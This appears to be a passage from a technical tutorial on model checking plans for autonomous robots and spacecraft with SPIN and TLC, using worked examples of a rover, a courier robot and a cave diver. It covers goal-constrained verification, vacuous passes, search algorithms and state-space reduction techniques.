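Their claim, in SPIN's notation, was that no run satisfies `<>e_uplink`, where `e_uplink` marks the end of an uplink, the transmission of results to a spacecraft. In the first counterexample, the uplink came before any drilling, so they added the requirement of a full data buffer. That run could not have been extended to the whole experiment anyway. The rover starts with 75 units of energy, gains 25 from charging, and spends 70 on drilling and 30 on the uplink, so it would finish with none regardless of the order.

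When the team repeated the check on the repaired model, SPIN reported no errors. Since the claim was that no plan exists, this was bad news, and the team had to work out for themselves that power was the reason. The possible orders show it:

| Starting power | Order | Power after each activity begins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | drill first | 5 | drilling cannot begin |
| 75 | charge, drill, uplink | 100, 30, 0 | the uplink cannot begin |
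| 85 | drill, charge, uplink | 15, 40, 10 | the plan works |
| 85 | charge, drill, uplink | 110, 40, 10 | the plan works if the battery can hold 110 |

If the reserve had been stated in an invariant instead of in the guards, SPIN could have printed the sequence 75, 100, 30, 0, which would have made the shortage obvious.

When the team raised the starting power to 85, they thought they also had to raise the capacity from 100 to 110. But the arithmetic in the guards shows that the rover never holds more than 85 units in the plan SPIN then found, which drills before charging. The rover would need a capacity of 110 only if it charged before drilling.

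The team then checked whether the repaired model still allowed an uplink without drilling. They expressed such a run as `!e_drill U e_uplink`. The operator U means "until", so the formula describes a run in which an uplink ends and no drilling has ended before it. SPIN found no such run, which this time was the desired result. The same check would also have passed on the rover with 75 units, because that rover could not complete an uplink at all. The result was informative only because the team already knew that a plan with an uplink existed.

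Havelund and colleagues also give a version of this property that must hold on all runs: `<>e_uplink -> <>(e_drill & <>e_uplink)`. If a run contains an uplink, it must also contain drilling followed by an uplink. Dead-end runs that never reach an uplink therefore do not violate the property.

### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

When an engineer checks a whole planning model for safety, runs that never reach the goal can cause false alarms. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, found an example in the earlier NASA study by Smith and colleagues. A spacecraft had a buffer for four blocks of data and two activities that consumed data, and its goal was to schedule five activities that produced data. SPIN returned a run that used both consuming activities while the buffer was still empty. Four producing activities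 then filled the buffer, leaving no room for the fifth activity's data. But a planner given the goal of five would reject this sequence, because it schedules only four.

Shrinah and Eder worry that engineers may try to get rid of the alarm by adding restrictions to the model that block useful plans or introduce real faults. They also worry that engineers may stop paying attention and overlook a counterexample that a planner could actually produce.

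Their remedy is to accept a violation only if the same run also achieves the goal. It takes three steps, where *p* is the safety condition and *g* is the goal:

1. Check that some run achieves *g*.
2. Add "*g* does not yet hold" to the guard of every action, so that each run ends when it reaches the goal.
3. Check the property ¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*) on the modified model, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

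A counterexample to this property is a run that breaks *p* and achieves *g*. If there is none, every run satisfies ¬F ¬*p* or ¬F *g*. Since ¬F ¬*p* is equivalent to G *p*, this means F *g* → G *p*, so any run that achieves the goal is safe throughout. Stopping at the goal removes no plans, because a planner also stops there. Shrinah and Eder conclude from this that their method returns a counterexample exactly when a planner could produce an unsafe plan for that goal.

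The proof does not fully meet their definition, which counts a counterexample as valid only if the plan is non-redundant, meaning that no shorter selection of its actions, in the same order, would achieve the goal. Ending each run when the goal is reached removes later superfluous actions but not earlier ones. For example, plan C is plan B with a stop for charging. If the goal is only to reach cell 4, the stop is redundant, yet SPIN could still return plan C as a counterexample to the deadline. This can cause an unnecessary alarm, but it cannot hide a violation by a plan that reaches the goal.

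Shrinah and Eder tried the method on a planning problem about a cave diver, who uses one oxygen tank for every swim between neighbouring places and one for every photo. The diver must never be inside the cave without a full tank within reach. The goal is to photograph the first location and return to the surface. They ran four checks:

| What the check required | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Safety only | The diver enters with one tank, swims in and has no oxygen left |
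| Safety, with the photo as the goal | The diver enters with two tanks, takes the photo and cannot swim back |
| Safety, with the full goal, but runs may continue after it | The diver returns with the photo, dives again with the last tank and drowns |
| Safety, with the full goal, and runs end there | None |

They dismiss the first three counterexamples as runs that no planner would produce for a legitimate goal. That seems too quick for the one in which the diver takes the photo and cannot swim back. If an operator enters the photo as the goal and forgets the return, a planner may well produce that plan. In the model, the diver's survival depends on every goal including the return.

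Their experiments counted the states the method examined on artificial models. The first model had four variables with values from 0 to 31, and the goal was to bring one of them to 14. If the error lay beyond the goal, an ordinary check stopped when it found the error, while the goal-constrained check searched the whole state space to confirm that no valid counterexample existed. If the error came before the goal, the goal-constrained check again examined more states, because it still had to find a way to the goal after finding the error.

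In the second model, which contained no error, the goal-constrained check in SPIN examined fewer states than the ordinary one because it did not search past the goal. With MIPS-XXL, a planner used as a second checking tool, this saving disappeared once the goal was more than three steps away. The experiments do not show how common false alarms are in planning models of real vehicles, and an engineer would need to know that to decide whether the extra work is worthwhile.

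### When a vehicle abandons its plan

The method assumes that the vehicle will finish the plan. Suppose the cave diver sets out with three tanks, just enough to swim in, take the photo and swim back. The camera jams, a second attempt uses the last tank, and the diver drowns. A model that allows a second attempt contains this run, but the goal-constrained check ignores it because the diver never returns to the surface and so does not achieve the goal. No planner would plan two attempts, but software that carries out plans may well repeat a failed action.

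The environment can have the same effect. If a headwind strands the courier in cell 3, the run never reaches the goal and the check discards it along with the silly runs, so the method is unsuitable for finding missed goals. It is also unnecessary for a fixed plan or a policy, where the robot has no choices left. Every run of such a model could happen to the vehicle, so a run that never reaches the goal is a real failure.

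A vehicle may also abandon its goal on purpose. If the whole plan was safe, so was the part already completed. But the vehicle now needs a new plan, which the original check did not cover because it starts from a place where no plan was supposed to start and may have a different goal. Shrinah and Eder suggest repeating their check for every goal, which they expect to be practical when there are few goals. To cover abandoned plans, an engineer would also have to repeat the check for every state in which a plan might stop.

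Such changes are routine on Mars. JPL began using Perseverance's onboard planner in October 2023 so that the rover could adjust when activities fail or end earlier or later than expected.

One alternative is to require safety at every step, even in runs that never reach the goal. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues do this in *Shielded FOND* for planning problems in which actions can have several outcomes. They compute a strategy that reaches the goal while a safety condition, the shield, holds after every step of every run the strategy can produce.

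### Vacuous passes

Plan A passed its deadline check because it never reached step 4, and the rover with 75 units would have passed the check for uplinks without drilling because it never completed an uplink. Logicians call such a pass vacuous. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) includes the usual textbook example, the property "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement", which holds in any system that never makes a request.

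Under one common definition, a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with anything else leaves the result unchanged. For an if-then property, the engineer can replace the right side with "false", which no state satisfies. The courier's deadline formula then becomes G(*step* = 4 → *false*), or G(*step* ≠ 4). If this passes too, step 4 never occurs, and the original pass was vacuous. The version of Plan A without the waiting lines passes this check. With those lines, SPIN refutes the formula by printing a run that reaches step 4, so the deadline check is no longer vacuous.

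Some vacuous passes are harmless. For example, the property "whenever the robot charges, it is in cell 2" passes vacuously for plan B because the robot never charges in that plan. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues point out in *Vacuity in practice* that some definitions of vacuity take a long time to check, so an engineer may wait for results that don't matter.

Many commercial model checkers test for vacuity automatically. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that the hand-written checks on AI agents' work, mostly commands and test suites, have no equivalent, so vacuous passes go unnoticed. Software that monitors a vehicle while it runs can avoid the problem by withholding a verdict. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One property specified what the rover should do after inspecting a barrel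 and finding no cut in it. That situation never arose, so the monitor returned "unknown" instead of a pass.

The battery formula G(*charge* ≥ 1) has no "if" part, so the substitution test does not help with it. But the formula can still pass because of a modelling error, such as a guard that makes failure impossible or an update that does not subtract the charge. The engineer can look for such errors by raising the limit until the check fails. For plan C, "at least 2" passes and "at least 3" fails, so the robot's lowest charge is two units, one more than the reserve. If "at least 10" had also passed, the engineer would know that the model never drains the battery.

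## How the checker searches and what it reports

A checker tests the courier's formulas by beginning with the start state and finding the states that can follow it, then the states that can follow those. It examines each new state as it finds it.

### The algorithm

The checker keeps a list of states it has not finished exploring and a table of all the states it has found. For each state it also records a parent, the state from which the checker first reached it.

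```
todo    = [start]        # states with successors still to try
visited = {start}        # all states found so far
parent[start] = none
if start breaks the invariant: report a violation and stop

while todo is not empty:
    s = the first state in todo      # breadth-first search
        (or the last state in todo)  # depth-first search
    if s has a successor t still to try:
        if t is not in visited:
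            add t to visited
            parent[t] = s
            if t breaks the invariant:
                follow the parents from t back to start
                print this run, beginning with start, and stop
            add t to the end of todo
    else:
        remove s from todo

report a complete pass
```

A successor of *s* is a state reachable from *s* in one transition. If the model has several start states, the checker begins by testing them all and adding them to `todo`.

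In a breadth-first search, `todo` is a queue. The checker stays with the oldest state until it has tried all its successors, so it finds every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. In a depth-first search, `todo` is a stack. The checker moves on to each new state at once, follows one run to its end, and then backs up to the last state that still has an untried successor. According to Mercorio's *Model Checking for the Analysis and Control of Complex and Non-deterministic Systems* (2012), the Murphi checker offers both orders. SPIN searches depth-first by default, and TLC searches breadth-first by default.

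On plan B, a breadth-first search finds two states after step 1, with eight and seven units of charge. After step 2 it finds three states, although there are four wind patterns, because a single headwind leaves the robot with five units whether it comes in the first step or the second. When the checker reaches that state again, it finds the state in `visited` and does not explore it again.

### Why the search ends and misses nothing

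The checker adds a state to `todo` only when it first finds that state, and removes it after trying all its successors. Each state is therefore added at most once, so `todo` eventually becomes empty if the model has finitely many states.

At that point, the checker has found every reachable state. Each reachable state lies on some run, and the checker began its search with the first state of that run. It has put every state it found in `todo` and tried all of that state's successors, so it has also found each later state on the run.

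This proof assumes that the checker stores each state in full. If it stores only a short hash of each state, two states can have the same hash, and the checker then skips the second one and perhaps all the states reachable from it.

### The cost in states and transitions

The checker explores each state once and tries each transition once, so the running time is roughly proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. Memory depends mainly on the number of states, since all of them stay in `visited` until the end. The checker doesn't need to store the transitions because it can compute them from the model.

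Plan B has 15 reachable states. Ten of them have two successors each, giving 20 transitions. Fourteen of these lead to new states and six to states the checker has already visited. SPIN prints similar figures after a search. In an example from Debian's *Pan.html*, a manual page for SPIN's verifier, SPIN stored 74 states and reached an already stored state 30 times, for a total of 104 transitions. SPIN's figures for the courier would differ slightly from those above because its states also include the current line of the program.

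The amount of work in a search depends only on the reachable states. Mercorio illustrates this with a toy model whose single variable has a declared range of 0 to 10 but never exceeds 5. Widening the range to 100 leaves the reachable states unchanged. Likewise, the courier has 1,170 combinations of values, but the search reaches only 15 of them.

States are also cheaper than runs. After *k* steps of plan B, the charge depends on how many headwinds the robot has met but not on when it met them. This number can be anything from 0 to *k*, so there are *k* + 1 states after step *k*. A plan with *n* such steps therefore has

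1 + 2 + … + (*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2

reachable states, but 2ⁿ runs. For the four steps of plan B this saves almost nothing, since there are 15 states and 16 runs. At 20 steps the figures are those of the long corridor in the first section, 231 states and 1,048,576 runs. But the saving disappears if the engineer adds a variable that records in which steps the wind blew. No two wind patterns then lead to the same state, and a plan with 20 steps has 2,097,151 states.

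This kind of search has become much faster. *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026), about a family of tools for analysing communicating processes, reports that the first realistic model had 74 states and initially took many hours. The current tools can generate more than 100,000 states per second on some models. According to *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025), programs that run on graphics processors, where many threads explore states at once, can be hundreds of times faster than the best programs on ordinary processors.

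Searching a model of a real robot can still take days. *PROSKILL* (2024) describes a language for programming robot skills and a complete search of a drone program written in it. The search took 112 hours on one processor and found 1.5 billion state classes (groups of states that differ only in their exact timing) and 23 billion transitions, about 15 per class.

### Breadth-first or depth-first

A breadth-first search finds states in order of their distance from the start, so the first violation it finds is one of the nearest, and following the parents back from it gives a shortest run. The checker can save work by testing each state as soon as it finds it, instead of waiting until the state comes up in the queue. *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (2025) points out that the first violation found this way is still one of the nearest.

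A depth-first search may return a longer counterexample than a breadth-first search. Suppose the engineer checks the speed limit on the courier's whole planning model, and the checker tries speed 1 before speed 2 and charging last, and tries calm air before a headwind. The breadth-first search stops at the fourth state it finds, with a one-step counterexample in which the robot drives from cell 0 to cell 2 at speed 2. The depth-first search first explores the moves to cells 1 and 2 at speed 1 and everything that can follow. It stops at its 33rd state, with a two-step counterexample in which the robot drives to cell 1 at speed 1 and then to cell 3 at speed 2.

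The depth-first search is quicker on plan B, stopping at its eighth state while the breadth-first search stops at its 13th. The battery can only fall below the reserve in the last step, so the breadth-first search has to go through all the states of the first three steps before it can find the violation. Both searches print the same run.

Breadth-first search usually needs more memory than depth-first search because its queue may contain a large part of the state space and it needs a parent for every state. In a depth-first search, as Merz notes in *Modeling and Developing Systems Using TLA+*, `todo` contains only the current run, so the checker can print the counterexample directly from it and doesn't need parents. Both searches need the table of visited states.

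In a depth-first search, SPIN's verifiers by default follow a run for at most 10,000 steps. *SPIN VERIFIER's ROADMAP*, a guide from SPIN's website, warns that a search that reaches this limit is incomplete. Lowering the limit to look for a shorter counterexample is unreliable, because the checker may first reach a state by a long route, just before the limit, and have no steps left to explore what follows. If it later reaches that state by a short route, it finds the state in `visited` and turns back. SPIN has an option that corrects for this but makes the search take longer.

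When any run will do, depth-first search is often the better choice. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) uses TLC to check whether a real program's log matches some run of a model. A depth-first search can stop as soon as it finds one matching run of the right length. Chandler and colleagues also search depth-first on board their robot, where the counterexample serves as the plan. In general, depth-first search could produce needlessly long plans, but their model is small because it covers only the robot's immediate surroundings.

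### Searching for loops

SPIN uses a nested depth-first search to find loops that violate a liveness property. For the courier that waits for pedestrians, the property is G F *clear* → F(*pos* = 4). A counterexample is a run that never enters cell 4 even though the path is clear infinitely often. The checker therefore looks for a loop that stays out of cell 4 and includes at least one state where the path is clear.

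An outer search explores the runs that stay out of cell 4. Before it backs out of each state in which the path is clear, it starts an inner search for a way from that state back to itself. If the inner search succeeds, the counterexample is the run to that state followed by the loop. If it fails, the states it visited cannot be part of any such loop, so later inner searches can skip them. The outer search therefore visits each state at most once, as do the inner searches combined, so the total work is at most about twice that of a single search.

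Gaiser and Schwoon (2009), in *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata*, describe two weaknesses of this method. It tends to return long counterexamples, and it may explore many more states after passing through a complete counterexample, because it only looks for the loop when it backtracks. They compared several algorithms on a large set of models, and their best one was about 33 per cent faster on average than the one SPIN used at the time. Running times depended almost entirely on how often a program computed the successors of a state.

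SPIN's breadth-first mode works only for safety properties. This doesn't affect the courier, whose three formulas are all invariants.

### The results for the three plans

| Plan | States | Runs | Speed limit | Reserve | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | Broken at step 2 in every run | Broken at step 3 in 7 runs | Met |
| B | 15 | 16 | Met | Broken at step 4 in 11 runs | Met |
| C | 18 | 16 | Met | Met | Missed in every run |

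In plan A, the robot enters cell 3 at speed 2 whatever the wind does. It then has three, two or one units left, and the last step uses two or three. If there was no headwind at all, it finishes with one unit, which is just enough. One headwind, in any step, leaves the battery empty. (The 14 states include four in which the robot has arrived and is waiting for the deadline.)

It is better to check the three formulas separately than to combine them into a single invariant, because the checker would then stop at the speeding and the engineer would not learn about the battery until the next check. SPIN can also continue after a violation and save a counterexample for each one it finds, but its guide advises against this in most cases because there may be an overwhelming number of counterexamples.

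Plan B never breaks the speed limit and arrives on time, but two headwinds are enough to take it below the reserve.

In plan C, the robot arrives at the charging point with six, five or four units and leaves with ten, nine or eight. It reaches cell 4 with at least two units, but only at step 5, after the deadline. If the recipient can wait and the engineer moves the deadline to step 5, plan C passes all three checks.

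After a complete search, SPIN also lists the lines of the model that no run used. For plan C, the list would include the line for a battery with more than six units at the charging point, since the robot never arrives there with that much. That omission is harmless, but if the list included the line that subtracts charge in a headwind, the engineer would know that the model had no wind in it.

### Reading and repairing a counterexample

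For the reserve in plan B, both searches print this run:

| Step | Wind | Cell | Speed | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | calm | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | calm | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | headwind | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | headwind | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The model has no variable for wind, so the engineer has to infer the wind from the drop in charge, which is two in calm air and three in a headwind. SPIN helps by saving the run in a file and replaying it in its simulator, which can show each line of the program as it executes.

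It is usually best to start reading an error trace at its last two states. *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* (2022) gives an example in which a network has to detect when all its computers have finished their work. After a change to the model, TLC found a violation. In the last step of the trace, the variable for "finished" became false while the one for "detected as finished" stayed true. An engineer who compares the states before and after that step can see immediately that it caused the violation.

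In the courier's run, the last step takes the charge from three to zero. By cell 3 the robot can no longer prevent this, so the engineer has to look further back for a state in which it had a better option. At step 2, the robot is at the charging point in cell 2 with six units. The remaining two steps may use six, and the reserve is one, so it needs seven. It is one unit short even though it has not met any wind yet.

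This suggests that the robot should always charge there, since it never arrives with more than six units. It also shows a fault in the policy from the modelling section, under which the robot charges only if it has fewer than five units. With six units, the robot would drive on and empty its battery in this run.

A repair that fixes the printed run may leave others failing, so the engineer has to repeat the check after each repair. If the robot started with 11 units, this run would end with one unit and satisfy the reserve, but a new check would find a run with three headwinds that ends with zero. The plan needs 13 units to pass in every wind pattern, and the battery holds only ten. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, automated this cycle of checking and repair for the rules by which groups of AI agents coordinate their work. A program passes each of TLC's counterexamples to a language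 model, which rewrites the rules, and TLC checks them again. Of 48 sets of rules, 62.5 per cent passed the first check, and none needed more than four repairs.

Charging at cell 2 turns plan B into plan C, which is late. A faster plan is to drive at speed 1 twice, charge, then drive from cell 2 to cell 4 at speed 2. It arrives at step 4 with at least two units and passes all three formulas, but its last step crosses cell 3 at twice the permitted speed, which the model as written does not detect. With the extra variable suggested earlier for such steps, every step at speed 2 would break the limit, because each one touches cell 2 or 3. The robot would then need all four steps for driving and have no time to charge. No plan can meet the three requirements in every wind, so the engineer has to change a requirement or fit a larger battery.

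Some counterexamples point to a fault in the model instead of the plan. *COBALT-TLA* (Blain, 2026) describes a program in which a language model writes models of systems that transfer assets between blockchains, and TLC checks them. When TLC finds a violation, the language model has to either confirm the fault or tighten a guard in the model it wrote. Because the program is used to find flaws that are assumed to exist, it treats even a pass as a sign of a modelling error.

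A model checker often finds a violation quickly but can take much longer to show that the repaired model has none. In *Reverse Engineering of Middleware for Verification of Robot Control Architectures*, Khalili, Natale and Tacchella (2014) used SPIN to check a model of communication software for the humanoid robot iCub. The model included a controller that waited for messages from a camera-based tracker and a force sensor. If the tracker stopped after 90 messages and the controller expected 100, the controller waited forever. SPIN found this after searching 1,930 states in 0.02 seconds. Once the controller no longer waited for missing messages, SPIN searched 19 million states to show that it could not get stuck, which took 91 seconds and used 1,300 megabytes of memory.

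### When the search does not finish

The checker may run out of memory or time before it finds a violation or empties `todo`. The result is then unknown, because the states it has not reached may include a violation. Blain's program therefore puts checks that exceed their time limit in a separate category.

If a breadth-first search of plan B runs out of memory after ten states, it has covered two thirds of the state space and the first three of the four steps without finding a violation. Yet the battery falls below the reserve in 11 of the 16 runs, and all the bad states are among the five left unchecked. The number of states checked is therefore a poor guide to the remaining risk. For a larger model, the engineer would not know what fraction of the states the checker had covered, because the total is unknown until the search is complete.

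If an unfinished breadth-first search has found no violation, none occurs within the steps it has fully explored. In this example, the robot keeps its reserve for three steps. An unfinished depth-first search gives no such assurance, because it may have followed some runs to the end without starting others that fail in their first step. If either search finds a violation before it stops, the result is as valid as one from a complete search, because the checker can print the run.

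Some limits are harder to notice. *UFO3* (2025) reports a TLC check of a program that distributes tasks to several devices. TLC generated 93,633 states, of which 7,168 were distinct, and finished with no states left to explore and no violations. But the check's settings included a bound on how many events could be waiting at once. TLC does not explore beyond a state that exceeds such a bound, and it does not report an error, so the pass covers only runs that stay within the bound. Xia and colleagues instead made their bounds invariants, so TLC reports a violation if a message queue grows too long, and somebody has to decide whether the bound or the design is wrong. SPIN has a similar option that reports an error when a run exceeds its depth limit.

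## The size of the state space and ways to reduce it

A search can run for hours and then run out of memory before it establishes whether the plan is safe. By roughly estimating the number of states beforehand, an engineer can tell whether a complete search is realistic or the model must first be made smaller.

### Counting the possible states

A state gives one value to every variable, so the number of possible states is the product of the variables' ranges. For variables with *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ values, it is *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₙ. This gave 1,170 for the courier, whose path has only five cells. A robot that drives around a warehouse and has to visit five places needs far more:

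| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Cell, on a grid of 100 by 100 | 10,000 |
| Heading | 4 |
| Speed | 6 |
| Charge, from 0 to 100 per cent | 101 |
| Five goals, each done or not | 2⁵ = 32 |

The product is 775,680,000. If the checker uses 16 bytes for each state, its table of visited states may need 12.4 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can hold. It does not take much to change that:

| Change to the model | Possible states | Memory |
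|---|---|---|
| None | 775,680,000 | 12.4 GB |
| A sixth goal | 1.6 billion | 25 GB |
| Cells half as wide | 3.1 billion | 50 GB |
| Cells a tenth as wide | 78 billion | 1.2 TB |
| A second robot | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 300,000 TB |

Both robots work through the same five goals, but the second robot has its own cell, heading, speed and charge, which multiply the number of states. Engineers call this multiplication state explosion. The figures for smaller cells are somewhat low, because smaller cells usually need finer units of time and charge too.

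Longer plans also take more computation. In *CommonUppRoad*, Gu, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated driving scenarios into models for UPPAAL, a checker for systems with clocks, and used it to compute all the safe ways to drive. When they moved the start further from the goal and allowed more time steps, the computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps. They avoided one source of growth by writing the road map, the fixed obstacles and the goal area as constants. A constant has only one value, so even a detailed map doesn't increase the number of states.

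### Possible and reachable states

The product is only an upper limit on the number of reachable states, and it can be far too high. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for a drone controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the drone works through at every clock tick. The model had about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ possible states, but only about 7.5 million of them, or one in 430 million, were reachable.

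They then rewrote the tree to keep its memory in ordinary variables instead of special nodes. This left about 95,000 reachable states, and the time to check that the drone stayed within its height limits fell from 87 seconds to half a second.

However, the rewritten tree is a different controller. In the original, a node still running a low-battery manoeuvre could prevent the drone from detecting that its battery had become critical, so it failed to land. The nodes the team removed caused this fault. Checking the smaller model is therefore useful only if the drone flies with the rewritten tree.

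The number of reachable states also depends on how finely the model divides an action. Serbinowska and colleagues encoded one tree of 263 nodes in two ways. The model had about 74,000 reachable states and one check took 53 seconds when every node had a separate transition, compared with about 765 states and 0.11 seconds when a single transition covered a whole tick. The single-transition encoding is sound if nothing outside the tree changes during a tick, which the team assumed. The courier's `atomic` blocks rest on a similar assumption, that nothing else happens between the lines that update the charge and the position.

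### Dropping irrelevant variables

Checking a property may not require every variable in the model. To find the required set, called the cone of influence, a program starts with the variables in the property. It then adds every variable that a guard or update uses to determine one already in the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. Deleting the variables outside the cone is sound because they cannot affect the variables in the property.

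For plan B's speed limit, the list contains the position, the speed and the current place in the plan. It omits the charge, since the robot drives the same way whether the battery is full or nearly empty. Omitting the charge reduces the 15 states to five. For the policy that charges in cell 2 when the battery is low, the list must include the charge, because the charge determines when the robot drives.

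A modeler may add a variable that nothing reads just because it is convenient. If the courier's model stored the wind of the last step, counterexamples would be easier to read, but plan B would have 21 reachable states instead of 15.

The translation program that Havelund and colleagues wrote for NASA's planning models computes the cone of influence automatically. But Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, gained nothing from cone-of-influence reduction on a BMW vehicle control system, probably because the system chose its operating mode based on the states of all its components, so almost every variable mattered.

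### Skipping equivalent orders

Suppose two robots in different buildings each make four moves, and either may move next. Their positions can combine in 5 × 5 = 25 ways, and the eight moves can occur in 70 orders, all ending in the same state. If the checker lets one robot finish before the other starts, it visits only nine states. For three robots, the number of states falls from 125 to 13.

Partial-order reduction is the general form of this shortcut. It applies to actions that are independent, meaning that neither can make the other possible or impossible and that both orders lead to the same state. The states that the checker skips must also make no difference to whether the property holds. Suppose the two robots share a path and the engineer wants to know whether they can ever be in cell 2 together. If the checker moves one robot to the end before it moves the other, it never reaches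 a state with both in cell 2 and misses the collision. In a model with loops, the checker must also avoid postponing an action forever.

According to Fritzsch and colleagues, this reduction accounts for most of SPIN's power. SPIN determines from the text of the model which actions are independent, and it tends to treat actions as dependent if they use anything that several processes share. In the drilling rover's model, all three activities draw on or add to the same power variable, so the reduction would probably help little.

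The reduction does not shrink the courier's state space. Calm air and a headwind are alternative outcomes of one action, and they leave different amounts of battery charge, so the checker has to follow both. The reduction also does not help when all the robots in a model move at the same time in each step, because their moves cannot occur in different orders.

### Treating identical robots alike

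If two robots are identical, the state with robot 1 at the door and robot 2 at the charger has the same future as the state with their places swapped, so the checker needs to store only one of them. *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) defines this kind of symmetry as a renaming of variables that leaves both the model and the property unchanged.

Symmetry reduction is sound only if both the robots and the property being checked are symmetric. "No robot runs out of charge" treats the robots alike, but "robot 1 delivers the parcel" does not, so the reduction would be unsound for it. It would also be unsound if one robot had an older battery. The warehouse robot's five goals are in different places, so the checker cannot treat them as interchangeable either. If they were interchangeable, the checker would need to track only the number of goals done, from zero to five, instead of 32 combinations.

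For two robots, symmetry reduction removes at most about half of the states. In the warehouse, this leaves 9.4 × 10¹⁵ states, which is still far too many to check. For *n* robots, the saving can approach a factor of *n*!, or about 3.6 million for ten robots, but each extra robot multiplies the number of warehouse states by 24 million. Pacheco likewise observes that symmetry reduces the number of cases, but that the number still grows exponentially.

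### Keeping only the lowest charge

Another reduction suits batteries particularly well. When the checker finds several states with the same step, position and speed, it keeps only the one with the lowest charge. For plan B this leaves five states:

| Step | All charges | Charge kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8, 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6, 5, 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | −2 |

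Suppose two robots differ only in their charge. The robot with less charge can make any move the other can. If both make the same move in the same wind, they arrive in the same cell at the same speed, and the robot that had less charge still has no more than the other. This also holds at the charging point, where each gains four units or fills its battery. So if the robot with more charge can ever fall below the reserve, the other can too, which makes this reduction sound for battery exhaustion. It doesn't hide speeding or lateness either, because both robots follow the same route at the same speed.

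For the courier's fixed plans, the engineer gets the same effect by deleting the line for calm air. Plan A then has 5 states instead of 14, and plan C has 6 instead of 18. Plan B's counterexample is still a real run, the one with a headwind in every step. The engineer no longer learns that plan B fails in ten other wind patterns, but one failing run is enough to reject the plan.

The argument does not hold if the robot acts differently when its charge is low. Under the policy where the robot charges in cell 2 if it has fewer than five units, it arrives there with six, five or four. If the checker keeps only the state with four units, the robot charges to eight and reaches cell 4 with at least two, so the reserve check passes. But the checker has then discarded the states with five and six units, in which the robot drives on without charging and two more headwinds leave it with −1 or 0.

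A guard can cause the same problem. If it prevents the robot from driving with fewer than four units of charge, only a state with more charge lets the robot reach a later cell and speed there, and the checker may have discarded that state.

In the warehouse model, keeping one charge for each combination of the other variables would reduce the limit from 775,680,000 states to 7,680,000, or from 12.4 gigabytes to 123 megabytes. The saving in time may be smaller because the model has no step count, so the robot can return to a cell with less charge than before. The checker must then replace the stored charge and explore from there again, possibly many times.

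### Storing less than the whole state

A model checker can also save memory without removing states. The warehouse robot's variables fit into 31 bits, so a compact encoding needs only four bytes per state. For searches that are still too large for memory, Mercorio extended a planner based on Murphi to keep its data on disk, although disks are much slower. The user can also pause the search and resume it later, even on another computer.

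Other techniques save more but may skip states. In fingerprinting, also called hash compaction, the checker computes a number of *b* bits from each state and stores only that number. For *n* states with evenly spread fingerprints, the chance that at least two share one, so that the checker skips a state, is approximately

*n*² / 2ᵇ⁺¹,

as long as the result is much smaller than one. TLC uses fingerprints of 64 bits. For the 775,680,000 warehouse states, the formula gives a chance of about 1.6 per cent, and for a million states less than one in thirty million. With 32 bits, the larger search would be certain to omit states.

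Bitstate hashing goes further. The checker sets aside *m* bits of memory, all zero at first. It computes *k* positions from each state and sets the bits there to one. If it finds that all *k* bits are already set, it treats the state as visited, although several other states may have set them. After it has stored *n* states, the chance that it wrongly skips the next new one is approximately

(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))ᵏ.

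With one gigabyte of memory (8 billion bits) and three positions per state, this chance rises to 1.6 per cent by the end of the warehouse search. It averages about 0.4 per cent over the whole search, so the checker would skip more than three million states. It would also miss any state reachable only through them.

Any violation found this way is still real, but a pass is weaker evidence because the search may have skipped states. Repeating the search with different hash functions helps, since it will usually skip different states.

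Havelund and colleagues used bitstate hashing in 2008 on the planning model of NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite. The model had well over 100 activities in about 7,300 lines, from which their program generated about 4,000 lines of Promela. They searched it for the data-recorder conflict that had worried its designers:

| States explored | One processor | Eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
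| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

Neither search found a violation. SPIN ran nearly eight times as fast on eight processors as on one. On one processor, it explored between 11,000 and 15,000 states per second. At 11,000 states per second, exploring the warehouse model would take about 19 hours.

Neither search was complete, and the team did not report what fraction of the state space it had covered. They say their method can verify "with high probability" that a model has no unsafe plans. The two runs do not really support that claim, because nobody can calculate the probability without knowing how many states were left unexplored.

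### The drone policy that defeated three checkers

A model with a few hundred thousand states can be harder to check than one with billions. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet tried five checkers on a drone that inspects electricity pylons. The drone's policy reads 16 variables, such as whether it is flying, its battery state and its radio link quality. These variables have 221,184 combinations of values, and for each one the policy selects some of 17 actions. The drone repeats this selection at a fixed rate, for instance every 100 milliseconds.

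The researchers first let every variable take any value at every step. They then looked at the counterexamples and added assumptions about the environment until the properties held. For example, they assumed that the drone can change its location only while it is flying.

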